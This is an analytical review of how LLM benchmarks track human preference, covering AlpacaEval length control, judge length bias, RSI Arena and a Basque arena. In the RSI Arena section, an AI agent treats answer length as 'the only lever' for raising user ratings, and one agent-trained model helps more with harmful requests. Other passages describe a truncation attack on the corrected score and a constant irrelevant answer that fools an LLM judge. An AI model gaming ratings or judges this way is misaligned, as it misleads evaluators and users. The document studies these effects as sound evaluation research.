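The fit has two stages because all models share the difficulty values γ. In the first stage, Dubois and colleagues fit one regression to all models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at one, and keep only the difficulty values. In the second stage, they take these values as given and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. They use cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to avoid overfitting.

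Fitting each model separately means that adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change existing scores. Refitting the difficulty values each time would be slightly more accurate, but Dubois and colleagues did not think the gain was worth repeatedly changing old scores. AlpacaEval adopted the length-controlled win rate as its default on 12 March 2024 and continued to show the raw win rate beside it.

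### What the correction changed

All the numbers in this table are win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo's plain answers.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, corrected | Plain, raw | Plain, corrected | Detailed, raw | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
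| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10. Dubois and colleagues summarize the table by dividing the standard deviation across the three prompts by the size of the scores, and by this measure the spread fell from about 25% to 10%. (AlpacaEval's documentation has 21% and 6%, evidently from a slightly different calculation.)

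The improvement is less even across models than these summaries suggest. Mixtral's scores became almost constant, but Claude 2.1's still vary by 12 points, down from 15, and the older GPT-4's by 12, down from 14. For these two models, the spread relative to their scores fell mainly because the correction raised the scores. Alpaca 7B's relative spread did not fall at all. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raises its score from 25.3% to 30.3%, level with the older GPT-4 without such a request. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, since a terse answer can leave out a step the user needed, and the correction isn't meant to hide that.

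Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over the 38 shared models. By the formula for Spearman's ρ, the typical gap between a model's AlpacaEval and Arena ranks shrank from about 3.8 to 2.2. That would be a useful gain, but the evidence for it is not strong. Dubois and colleagues' bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also compared several length corrections on the same Arena ratings, so the 0.98 may slightly overstate how well their chosen method works.

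The correlation is lower for other sets of models. LMSYS found 0.91 across 20 top models, and researchers who measured it again in 2025 found 0.746. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which presents a rival benchmark, reports 82.14% for a set of nine models. Seven models whose squared rank differences add up to 10 would give exactly this value, so two of the nine probably had no AlpacaEval score. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.97, so the result shows little more than that the correlation is not always 0.98.

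The correction also reordered the leaderboard. These are some of the models that moved, with scores from March 2024:

| Model | Average answer length (characters) | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
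| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

After the correction, models from commercial developers mostly rose, because they tend to give shorter answers. Open models whose developers had trained them further on preference data fell the most. Snorkel's open model, derived from Mistral, led Claude 3 Opus by almost six points on the raw leaderboard but was ten points behind after the correction.

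Dubois and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with open models having exploited the length bias. This need not have been deliberate, because ordinary preference training also lengthens answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested the Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, a common way of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The smallest model's average answer grew from 204 to 283 words, and its raw win rate rose by 4.7 points. The gain was 3.2 points when its answers were compared with GPT-4 answers of similar length. The largest model gained 8.3 points on the raw measure and 7.0 points against answers of similar length. The raw score therefore exaggerates the benefit of this training, but most of the improvement was real.

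### Two simpler corrections

Others had already proposed simpler fixes. The *length-balanced* win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for those where it wrote less. The *length-normalized* win rate is the raw score divided by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several such functions and kept the best, a rescaled logistic curve.

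| Score | Correlation with Arena | Spread across the three prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

The last column comes from an attack that cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The length-balanced score performs very poorly here because, when nearly all the answers are tiny, the group of longer answers contains only a few that the attacker picked for being good, yet it counts for half the score. Even without an attacker, a model that nearly always writes more than the baseline has so few answers in the shorter group that its score becomes unstable.

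The choice between the other two corrections, length normalization and regression, is closer. Length normalization is simpler and less affected by truncation, and a difference between 0.96 and 0.98 over 38 models could easily be chance. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it estimates a defined quantity, its result still reads as a win rate, and its figures were somewhat better.

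The regression is also easy to extend to other suspected biases by adding a term for each. Li and colleagues tested a related correction, style control, on Arena-Hard's GPT-4 Turbo judge. Style control adjusts for formatting as well as length, and it reduced the Pearson correlation between a model's score and its average answer length from 0.36 to 0.19. Arena has also applied style control to human votes.

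### Attempts to game the corrected score

The truncation attack exploits how the regression separates the effect of answer length from the model's strength. An attacker leaves intact the answers that clearly beat baseline answers of about the same length, and cuts the rest to a few characters. The short answers lose and the intact ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate if every answer were full length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected win rate was 25.9%.

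The defense is a penalty on the size of φ, which makes the regression attribute as much as it can to the model term and only the remainder to length. The penalty lowered the attacked score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models. The attacked score is still more than three times the raw score. But GPT-4 would not have gained from the attack, because the three older versions of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had corrected scores between 30.2% and 38.1% with their answers intact.

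A more ordinary method, setting a word limit, also changes the corrected score. For *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then ran it on AlpacaEval with different limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The original Llama model scored 22.9%, but with the best limit the trained model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a considerably stronger model by this benchmark. The six-point range is small compared with the 41-point swing in GPT-4 Turbo's raw score, but large for the leaderboard of March 2024, where eight of the top fifteen models had corrected scores between 27.6% and 31.5%.

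Length control also doesn't stop answers from manipulating the judge directly. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a program giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction could reach a top-ranked length-controlled win rate.

### Models that always write more than the baseline

To estimate how a model would do at the baseline's length, the regression needs some of the model's answers to be near that length, a requirement statisticians call positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a paper on training methods, points out that AlpacaEval never checks whether this requirement is met.

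Suppose every answer from the invented model described earlier is between two and four standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The tanh is then between 0.96 and 1, so the length term is practically a constant and the regression can't separate it from the model term. A model term of −0.4 with a φ of 0.8 predicts nearly the same verdicts as a model term of +0.4 with a φ of zero, so the data hardly favor either, but the corrected win rate is 40% in the first case and 60% in the second. The penalty on φ pulls the fit toward the 60% figure.

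This may have happened in one of that paper's experiments. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from a stronger model, after which it wrote 1,883 more characters per answer. Its length-controlled win rate looked disproportionately high compared with its score on MixEval-Hard, the benchmark with answer keys that tracks Arena closely. The researchers suspect that positivity was violated but did not test this. They suggest prompting such a model for shorter answers until some match the baseline's length.

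Figures from Hu and colleagues suggest that the error can also go the other way. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions within five word ranges and scored each set against the model's usual answers, which average 364 words.

| Requested length (words) | Average length (words) | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
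| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

For answers of up to 800 words, the correction works well, reducing a raw range of 50 points to about 10. In the last row, the raw score falls by 4 points and the corrected score by 18. Answers of 913 words are probably longer than the baseline's on nearly every instruction, so the regression has to extrapolate. Padding may explain part of the fall, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

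### Whether length is part of quality

All of this assumes that a benchmark should remove the effect of length. Hu and colleagues object that length usually matters because longer answers contain more information. They split an answer's quality into two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, which don't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, measured by a form of entropy, and it grows with length.

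In tests using GPT-4's answers and the usual GPT-4 judge, pasting each answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding anything new, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Asking for thorough coverage of all relevant aspects raised the win rate to 65.8%. In these tests, then, the judge rewarded material that longer answers tend to contain, rather than length itself. The length term in the regression removes credit for that material as well as for padding.

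Hu and colleagues then asked 25 people who work with language models to compare the same answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4, and its last row is for a prompt that asks for detail, relevance and logic together.

| GPT-4's answers | Human raters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

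The raw score is closer to the human verdicts than the length-controlled score is in all three rows, as it is for all three kinds of answer from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. The last row is especially strong evidence against the correction, because two thirds of the human verdicts favored answers that length control rated as no better than the baseline.

Dubois and colleagues estimate a direct effect, the part of a model's advantage that would remain at equal length, and they list the wish to compare answers as if they had the same length as a simplifying assumption. A concise answer that loses because it leaves things out can still get a respectable corrected score, because the score refers to a longer answer that the model did not write. By this standard, a gap between the corrected score and the raters' verdicts is not an error. But the raw score may better predict which answers users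 will like, if that is what a developer wants to know.

The direct effect is also hard to estimate correctly. The epidemiological review says that a controlled direct effect can be estimated only if no variable left out of the analysis influences both the exposure and the outcome, or both the mediator and the outcome. The second condition is doubtful here, where the mediator is length. A model that knows a lot about a topic will probably write both more and better about it. The difficulty values are shared across models, so they can't account for one model's knowledge. The regression would then attribute some of the benefit of knowledge to length and correct too much.

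The correction improved agreement with Arena even though Arena's voters see the full answers and are free to reward length. The two findings concern different comparisons. Hu and colleagues varied the length of one model's answers by asking for more or less content, while the Arena correlation compares 38 models whose answers differ in length because of how their developers trained them. Extra length from training may be a weaker sign of extra content than extra length on request. The raters were also different people, and a rank correlation is unaffected by score errors that leave the models' order unchanged.

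The Meta and New York University researchers argue that many requests don't determine how long the answer should be. Someone who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want a few sentences or several pages, depending on the situation and on whether they are reading the answer on a laptop or listening to it. Length control uses the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answer as the standard for comparison, which is convenient but arbitrary.

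An alternative is to put a word limit in each instruction. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and any answer over it loses automatically. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version broke the limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. Padding an answer doesn't help in this test, but the ranking depends heavily on how well models count words, and few users set a word limit.

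Hu and colleagues keep AlpacaEval's instructions but change the baseline answers. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer in the same word range. With this change, the judge's win rates were within about one point of the human win rates for GPT-4's three kinds of answers. However, GPT-4 wrote the baseline answers to a specified length, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge may make them worse than answers of natural length.

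### Length bias in other judges

The published length-controlled scores use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and other judges differ in whether they favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three, including a Llama model, clearly favored the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favored the shorter one. When the shorter answer was truncated and missing content, all five chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases.

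When an LLM judge is used to predict user votes, its preference for longer answers is a problem only to the extent that it exceeds people's own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, found that GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers exceeded that of human raters by 11.3 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 9.9, while the preference of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, was about 2 points weaker than the raters'. When the human raters called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time on average, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A correction that removes the whole effect of length removes more than these gaps, because it also removes the part of the preference that human raters share.

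## Studies that collected their own human judgments on a chosen set of models

Leaderboard comparisons use whichever models have both a benchmark score and an Arena rating. Researchers who collect their own judgments can choose the models, judges and prompt sources, and run every benchmark under the same settings. They can then study which kinds of requests a benchmark predicts human preference well for, or how retraining a model changes both its benchmark scores and human judgments of it. But these studies usually cover few models.

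Three of these studies differ in what they varied. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes from one family. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained differently from the same base model. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) compared models in Basque and also ran many of the benchmarks in English and Spanish.

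| | Models | Judges | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 4 | 2,104 paid annotators | 13,372 conversations, each with at least three ratings |
| Huang and colleagues | 10, plus a reference model | Visitors at a conference and online | 1,291 accepted votes in the first round |
| Sainz and colleagues | 21 | About 1,680 Basque speakers | 12,890 preferences |

### Four models of one family

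Schaeffer and colleagues used the four chat versions of Meta's open Llama 2 model, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They assembled 11,291 single-turn items and 2,081 longer conversations, sorted by type of request. The prompts ranged from "How do I make minestrone soup?" to coding problems and attempts to get a harmful answer. Annotators compared a Llama answer with one from GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 (Llama strongly preferred) to 7 (GPT-3.5 strongly preferred). Averaging these ratings by type of request gave 55 human scores per model.

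The team also computed 160 benchmark scores per model, counting each MMLU subject separately, and correlated every benchmark score with every human score. Most of the correlations were strongly positive. ARC and several MMLU subjects, including nutrition, sociology and public relations, had some of the highest average correlations. SIQA, a test about social situations, had one of the weakest. Ni and colleagues found a high correlation for ARC-C and a poor one for SIQA using other models and judges. This gives that part of the result some independent support.

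Human scores for safety, adversarial dishonesty and adversarial harmfulness were exceptions and correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into bad behavior, or that existing safety benchmarks may not be very good. Scores for language assistance (such as making a sentence friendlier) and open question answering were also exceptions and had almost no correlation with most benchmarks.

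The number of annotators is large, but each correlation has only four data points, one per model. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random ranking would match the human order or its reverse one time in twelve. Even a perfect Spearman correlation of 1 is therefore not statistically significant. If all 160 benchmarks ranked the models at random, six or seven would match any given human ranking perfectly, and as many would reverse it. Chance alone would produce the result that Schaeffer and colleagues consider promising, which is that every human score correlated with at least some benchmarks in one direction or the other.

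Model size can explain why most of the correlations are positive, which would be unlikely by chance. The four models had similar training and differ mainly in size, and larger models tend to do better on exams and write better answers. Almost any test of general ability would therefore rank them in much the same order as the annotators did. The relationship is real, but it is weak evidence that MMLU could predict how annotators would rank four models of equal size from different developers.

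Model size also makes the negative correlations harder to interpret. If the larger Llama models did worse against GPT-3.5 on safety, every benchmark whose scores rise with size will correlate negatively with safety. Even a hundred such correlations would be closer to one observation about four models than to separate findings.

#### Why the correlations have three dimensions

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for patterns in the full 160-by-55 table of correlations. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into the fewest independent patterns that can reproduce it, and found three. They interpret one as general ability and the other two, which are subtler, as partly related to safety and to context or specialist knowledge.

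The number three is a matter of arithmetic. To compute a Pearson correlation, one first subtracts each test's mean over the four models and divides by its standard deviation. If Z holds the resulting benchmark scores, with one row per benchmark and one column per model, and H holds the human scores in the same form, the table of correlations is

$$C=\tfrac{1}{4}\,Z H^{\top}.$$

The four numbers in each row of Z sum to zero because the mean has been subtracted. Any three of them determine the fourth, so C can't contain more than three patterns, whatever the models are like. The same limit holds for Spearman's ρ, which applies Pearson's formula to ranks. Kendall's τ is not limited this way because it works on the six pairs of models, and the table of Kendall correlations does have a fourth pattern. The three patterns may still group the tests in an interesting way, but their number is not evidence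 that model quality has three dimensions.

In the last part of the study, the team tried to predict human scores from benchmark scores. They fitted a linear formula to three of the four models, used it to predict the fourth model's scores, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual scores. But with about 150 benchmark scores as inputs and only three models to fit, countless formulas fit perfectly, and Schaeffer and colleagues caution against reading too much into the result. A prediction from size alone might have done as well, since the 13-billion-parameter model will probably fall between the smaller and larger models in its family on most measures.

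### Ten assistants trained from one base model

The ten models in *RSI Arena* are all the same size because they were built from the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model. In autumn 2026, Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, six days to turn that base model into a chat assistant. Each agent chose its own data and training methods. The assistants therefore differ in their post-training, which is also where many developers make their day-to-day decisions.

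The team ran 20 benchmarks on the finished models and summarized the results as progress toward NVIDIA's own assistant, which NVIDIA had trained from the same base model. A model's progress on a benchmark is the percentage it closed of the gap between the base model's score and the assistant's.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 14.6, NVIDIA's assistant 66.0 and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra 46.0. The Astra-trained model therefore closed 31.4 points, or 61%, of the 51.4-point gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant. A model's overall progress is the median of this percentage over the 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA's assistant led the base model by more than 10 points, and it ranged from 32% to 76% across models.

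Visitors typed a question or drew one from a bank, compared two anonymous answers and voted, as on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. They also included comparisons in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. The ratings use 795 votes, which exclude comparisons in which the models could search the web.

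This table gives Spearman correlations with the ratings across the ten models. The figure for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, is calculated from the published scores and ratings. The team calculated the others.

| Measure | What it tests | Correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, scored by an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers, scored by an LLM judge | 0.85 |
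| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| Overall progress | Median of 12 benchmarks | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 0.26 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The correlation for overall progress exceeds this threshold, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.93. The interval for WildBench is 0.79 to 0.99, so its strong agreement with users is much better established. Part of that agreement may come from shared material, because WildBench's tasks and most of the questions in the bank that visitors could use were drawn from the WildChat conversations.

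The low figure for MMLU-Pro depends heavily on one model, which Muse Spark 1.3, an agent from Meta, trained on long chains of reasoning. The model ranked first of the ten on MMLU-Pro but ninth with users. Without it, MMLU-Pro's correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.60. It also scored 66.7% on AIME, a mathematics exam on which no other agent's model exceeded 20%. But long reasoning can also spoil an ordinary conversation. In the arena, the model's hidden reasoning used up the length limit in 8.6% of answers, and the site had to prompt the model for a final reply.

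AIME was also too hard for most of the other models. Three solved none of its 30 problems and five solved two or three on average, so their order on this test is mostly luck. Its correlation of 0.10 reflects the test's difficulty for these models more than whether mathematical skill matters to users.

GPQA's high correlation with user ratings is also misleading, because part of it comes from penalizing a formatting failure that users would never have noticed. GPQA requires a final line in a fixed format. The model trained by the agent Step 5 Preview left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far below the 25% that guessing would give. The Muse-trained model left it out of 1,335. Users happened to rate both models low as well. Without these two models, GPQA's correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.64.

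### Longer answers in the human votes

The median length of a model's answers correlated with its rating at 0.78, slightly more strongly than overall benchmark progress did. Among the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths, the longer answer won 72%. Its share rose from 57% for answers of nearly equal length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. AlpacaEval's crowd workers favored the longer answer less often (64% of the time), but they compared other models on other prompts.

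The lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers shorter than 150 characters 21% of the time. Many of those answers were probably incomplete, so the results don't show that voters simply like long answers. Formatting also mattered. Lists and bold text had somewhat larger effects than length when all of them were in the same regression.

Huang and colleagues also report ratings with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. The adjustment reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 points to 208. The correlation with benchmark progress changed only from 0.73 to 0.72, so a shared preference for long, well-formatted answers is unlikely to be the main reason benchmarks and users agreed. However, answer length still correlated with the adjusted ratings at 0.72, either because the adjustment missed part of the length effect or because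 the models that gave longer answers also gave better ones.

### Ranking models and predicting the effect of a change

All the correlations so far concern the order of different models, which is what a company choosing among finished models needs to know. A developer needs to know whether users will prefer the new version of a model to the old one. The second stage of *RSI Arena* is one of the few tests of this.

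Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own model, both answers from every comparison, and three more days to improve the model. They then repeated the benchmarks and opened a second arena. They measured each model's change in rating relative to NVIDIA's assistant, which took part in both arenas unchanged. Eight of the ten models gained, and the median change across all ten was a gain of 28 points. Benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 percentage points, and the correlation between the changes in rating and in benchmark progress was −0.19.

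Five of the ten models show how differently ratings and benchmark results changed. Style-adjusted rating changes are in points, and benchmark changes are in percentage points of progress.

| Agent that trained the model | Change in rating | Change in benchmark progress | Change in WildBench score | Median answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | +9.9 | 61 → 508 |
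| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | −1.1 | 326 → 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 | −1.4 | 342 → 460 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | −0.6 | 519 → 305 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −14 | +4 | 0.0 | 335 → 322 |

The MiniMax-trained model lost benchmark points mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs read. On GPQA, 1,435 of its answers lacked the required last line, up from 80. Voters didn't care about that line and preferred the new version. It also gave much more help with harmful requests, which didn't count against it in the ratings either.

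WildBench did little better than overall progress at predicting these changes. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with user ratings in the first stage and 0.79 in the second, but the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.26 between the change in each model's WildBench score and the change in its rating. WildBench scores did reflect the biggest improvement, that of the DeepSeek-trained model. The other nine models' scores moved by less than three points, in directions that had little relation to the changes in user ratings. The change in answer length predicted rating changes better, with a correlation of about 0.6, even though the ratings were already adjusted for length. One agent had concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and trained its model to write more.

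A simple model explains why changes are harder to predict. Suppose a benchmark score B and a user rating R both depend on a model's general ability G, and each also depends on something the other ignores:

$$B=G+u,\qquad R=G+v.$$

Here u might be skill at following an exam's answer format, and v might be a friendly tone. If u and v are unrelated to G and to each other, and both have variance s², the correlation between the benchmark and the rating is

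$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+s^2}.$$

Among models that differ a lot in ability, Var(G) might be 9 and s² might be 1, which gives a correlation of 0.9. If developers then retrain each model for a few days, general ability barely changes, so the variance of its changes might be 0.25. Format and tone can change as much as they differed between the original models, so s² is still 1. The correlation between the changes is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. It is lower in this example because most of what changed affects only the benchmark or only the users, not because either has become less reliable.

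A difference between two measurements contains the errors of both. Developers also tend to work on whatever they can measure or have been told about, which may raise one score without raising the other. For example, ranking models by AlpacaEval's raw win rate gave much the same order as ranking them by Arena users' votes, but asking a model for more detail was enough to inflate its win rate.

The evidence from *RSI Arena* is limited. With ten models, a correlation of −0.19 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to 0.52, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. Each rating is uncertain by roughly ±35 to 70 points, and five of the ten models' ratings changed by less than 15 points. The second arena also used different questions. The correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.30 in the second stage, but the models' ratings were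 also closer together by then, which tends to lower any correlation.

The Basque study contains a similar case with many more votes. Sainz and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, a chat model that writes poor Basque, and trained it further in several ways. The model trained on Basque text alone had an arena score of 942 and averaged 62.7% on the Basque benchmarks. Adding examples of instructions and answers raised the arena score to between 1038 and 1050, depending on the language of the examples, but raised the benchmark average to at most 64.2%. Nearly all of these benchmarks check which of several given options the model assigns the highest probability. A model can do well on them without being able to write helpful replies, which is what the instruction examples teach.

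Benchmark scores did reflect a larger and more general change. The original Llama model had an arena score of 722 and a benchmark average of 51.8%, while the version trained on both Basque text and English instructions reached 1038 and 64.2%. Learning Basque improved both scores, as the simple model predicts for a change in something they both depend on.

### Tests in the language of the users

Sainz and colleagues ran their arena for 14 days and opened it to anyone who spoke Basque. Participants judged content and language separately, because some models didn't write fluent Basque. Prizes for the most active participants attracted some people who voted carelessly to win, and the team removed them using automatic rules and manual review. Eighteen of the 21 models had 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3.1 family. The others were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 70-billion-parameter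 model that the team had adapted to Basque.

The average score on Basque benchmarks had a Spearman correlation above 0.80 with the arena's content, language and overall rankings. The correlation was positive but not statistically significant for the English benchmarks, and on average there was no correlation for the Spanish ones.

The contrast is visible within single benchmarks because the team ran ARC-C and part of MMLU in both Basque and English. The correlations in this table are calculated from the published scores of the 19 open models in the arena.

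| | In Basque | In English |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 0.78 | −0.33 |
| MMLU (subset) | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The original Llama 3.1 Instruct had the best English scores on both tests, including MMLU, among the 8-billion-parameter models in the arena, but Basque speakers ranked it last of all 21 models.

English benchmarks may still help predict preferences in other languages. The team had built most of these models to differ in how well they handled Basque, and those based on Llama's chat version lost some English ability as they improved in Basque. This trade-off helps explain why some of the English correlations are negative. In a more ordinary selection of models, the stronger ones would probably be better in both languages, and English scores would predict preferences better than they do here.

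A test's subject mattered as well as its language. Most of the tests with the strongest correlations, such as official language exams and trivia questions, were written in Basque rather than translated from English. BertaQA, a quiz with one part on Basque culture and another on global topics, exists in both languages. Its questions about Basque culture predicted the arena ranking about as well in English as in Basque, probably because participants often asked about local matters and these questions require local knowledge in either language.

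The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) provides similar evidence. Annotators compared anonymous answers to 47 questions translated from MT-Bench. The human ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with scores on Estonian exam questions and 0.79 with scores on word definitions. These were the two highest correlations among the benchmarks compared, so they probably overstate slightly how well the tests predict human ratings.

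A developer who wants to predict what a particular group of users will like should therefore start with tests in that group's language and on the subjects they ask about. Even those tests can rank two strong models in the wrong order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every Basque benchmark used to test both, but GPT-4o came first in the arena, with 1188 points to Claude's 1153.

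## Why the correlation falls when models are close in ability

Scores on ARC-C, a school science quiz, ranked models much as Arena users did, with a correlation of 0.85 in the comparison by Ni and colleagues, even though the quiz has little in common with a chat. The most likely reason is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on nearly all of them. A benchmark can therefore predict user votes without measuring what users care about, as long as the models differ a lot in general ability.

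### A common ability behind most tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for pairs from the same category. (Another passage on the same page gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the last two figures, which makes little difference here.) How models rank in mathematics therefore predicts how they rank in coding almost as well as another coding test would.

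Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found the same pattern in 77 open models that had not had chat training. They collected each model's scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-C, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all eight tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second component gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming.

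The 80% share is largely the same finding as Epoch AI's median correlation in a different form, though the two results come from different models and mostly different tests. If eight tests all had the same correlation c with one another, the first component would account for (1 + 7c)/8 of the variation in standardized scores. A share of 80% corresponds to a c of about 0.77, which is close to Epoch AI's median.

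In the simple model used earlier for the *RSI Arena* results, a general ability of this size is enough to produce the 2024 correlations. If general ability accounts for 80% of the variation in both a benchmark's scores and Arena ratings, the two correlate at 0.8. The 80% figure for Arena ratings is an assumption, since Ruan and colleagues did not include user votes.

General ability, in turn, depends heavily on the computing power used in training. Within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Newer models also tend to be trained with more compute and better methods, so Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank those two correctly. Another covers only models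 released since December 2024, whose order may well differ between benchmarks.

### How a narrower range lowers a correlation

Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and a short formula gives its size. Suppose Arena ratings follow a straight line when plotted against benchmark scores, with some scatter around it. If the correlation is r, the line accounts for a share r² of the variance in ratings and the scatter for the remaining 1 − r². Now keep only models whose benchmark scores lie close together, so that their standard deviation is u times what it was. The variance along the line shrinks to r²u², but the scatter stays as large as before. The new correlation is

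$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

ARC-C's correlation is 0.85. If the spread is 30% as wide as the original, the numerator is 0.255 and the denominator is √(0.2775 + 0.0650), or 0.585, so the correlation falls to 0.44. A starting correlation of 0.98 would fall only to 0.83.

| Remaining spread (u) | Starting at 0.85 | Starting at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.93 |
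| 30% | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.44 |

A benchmark whose correlation with user preference is 0.85 leaves 28% of the variance unexplained, seven times the 4% left by one with a correlation of 0.98. This unexplained variance has little effect on the order of models that are far apart in ability, but it largely determines the order of models that are close.

The formula is for Pearson's r and holds only approximately for rankings. It also assumes the scatter is the same for weak and strong models, which may not be true. The general point doesn't depend on these details.

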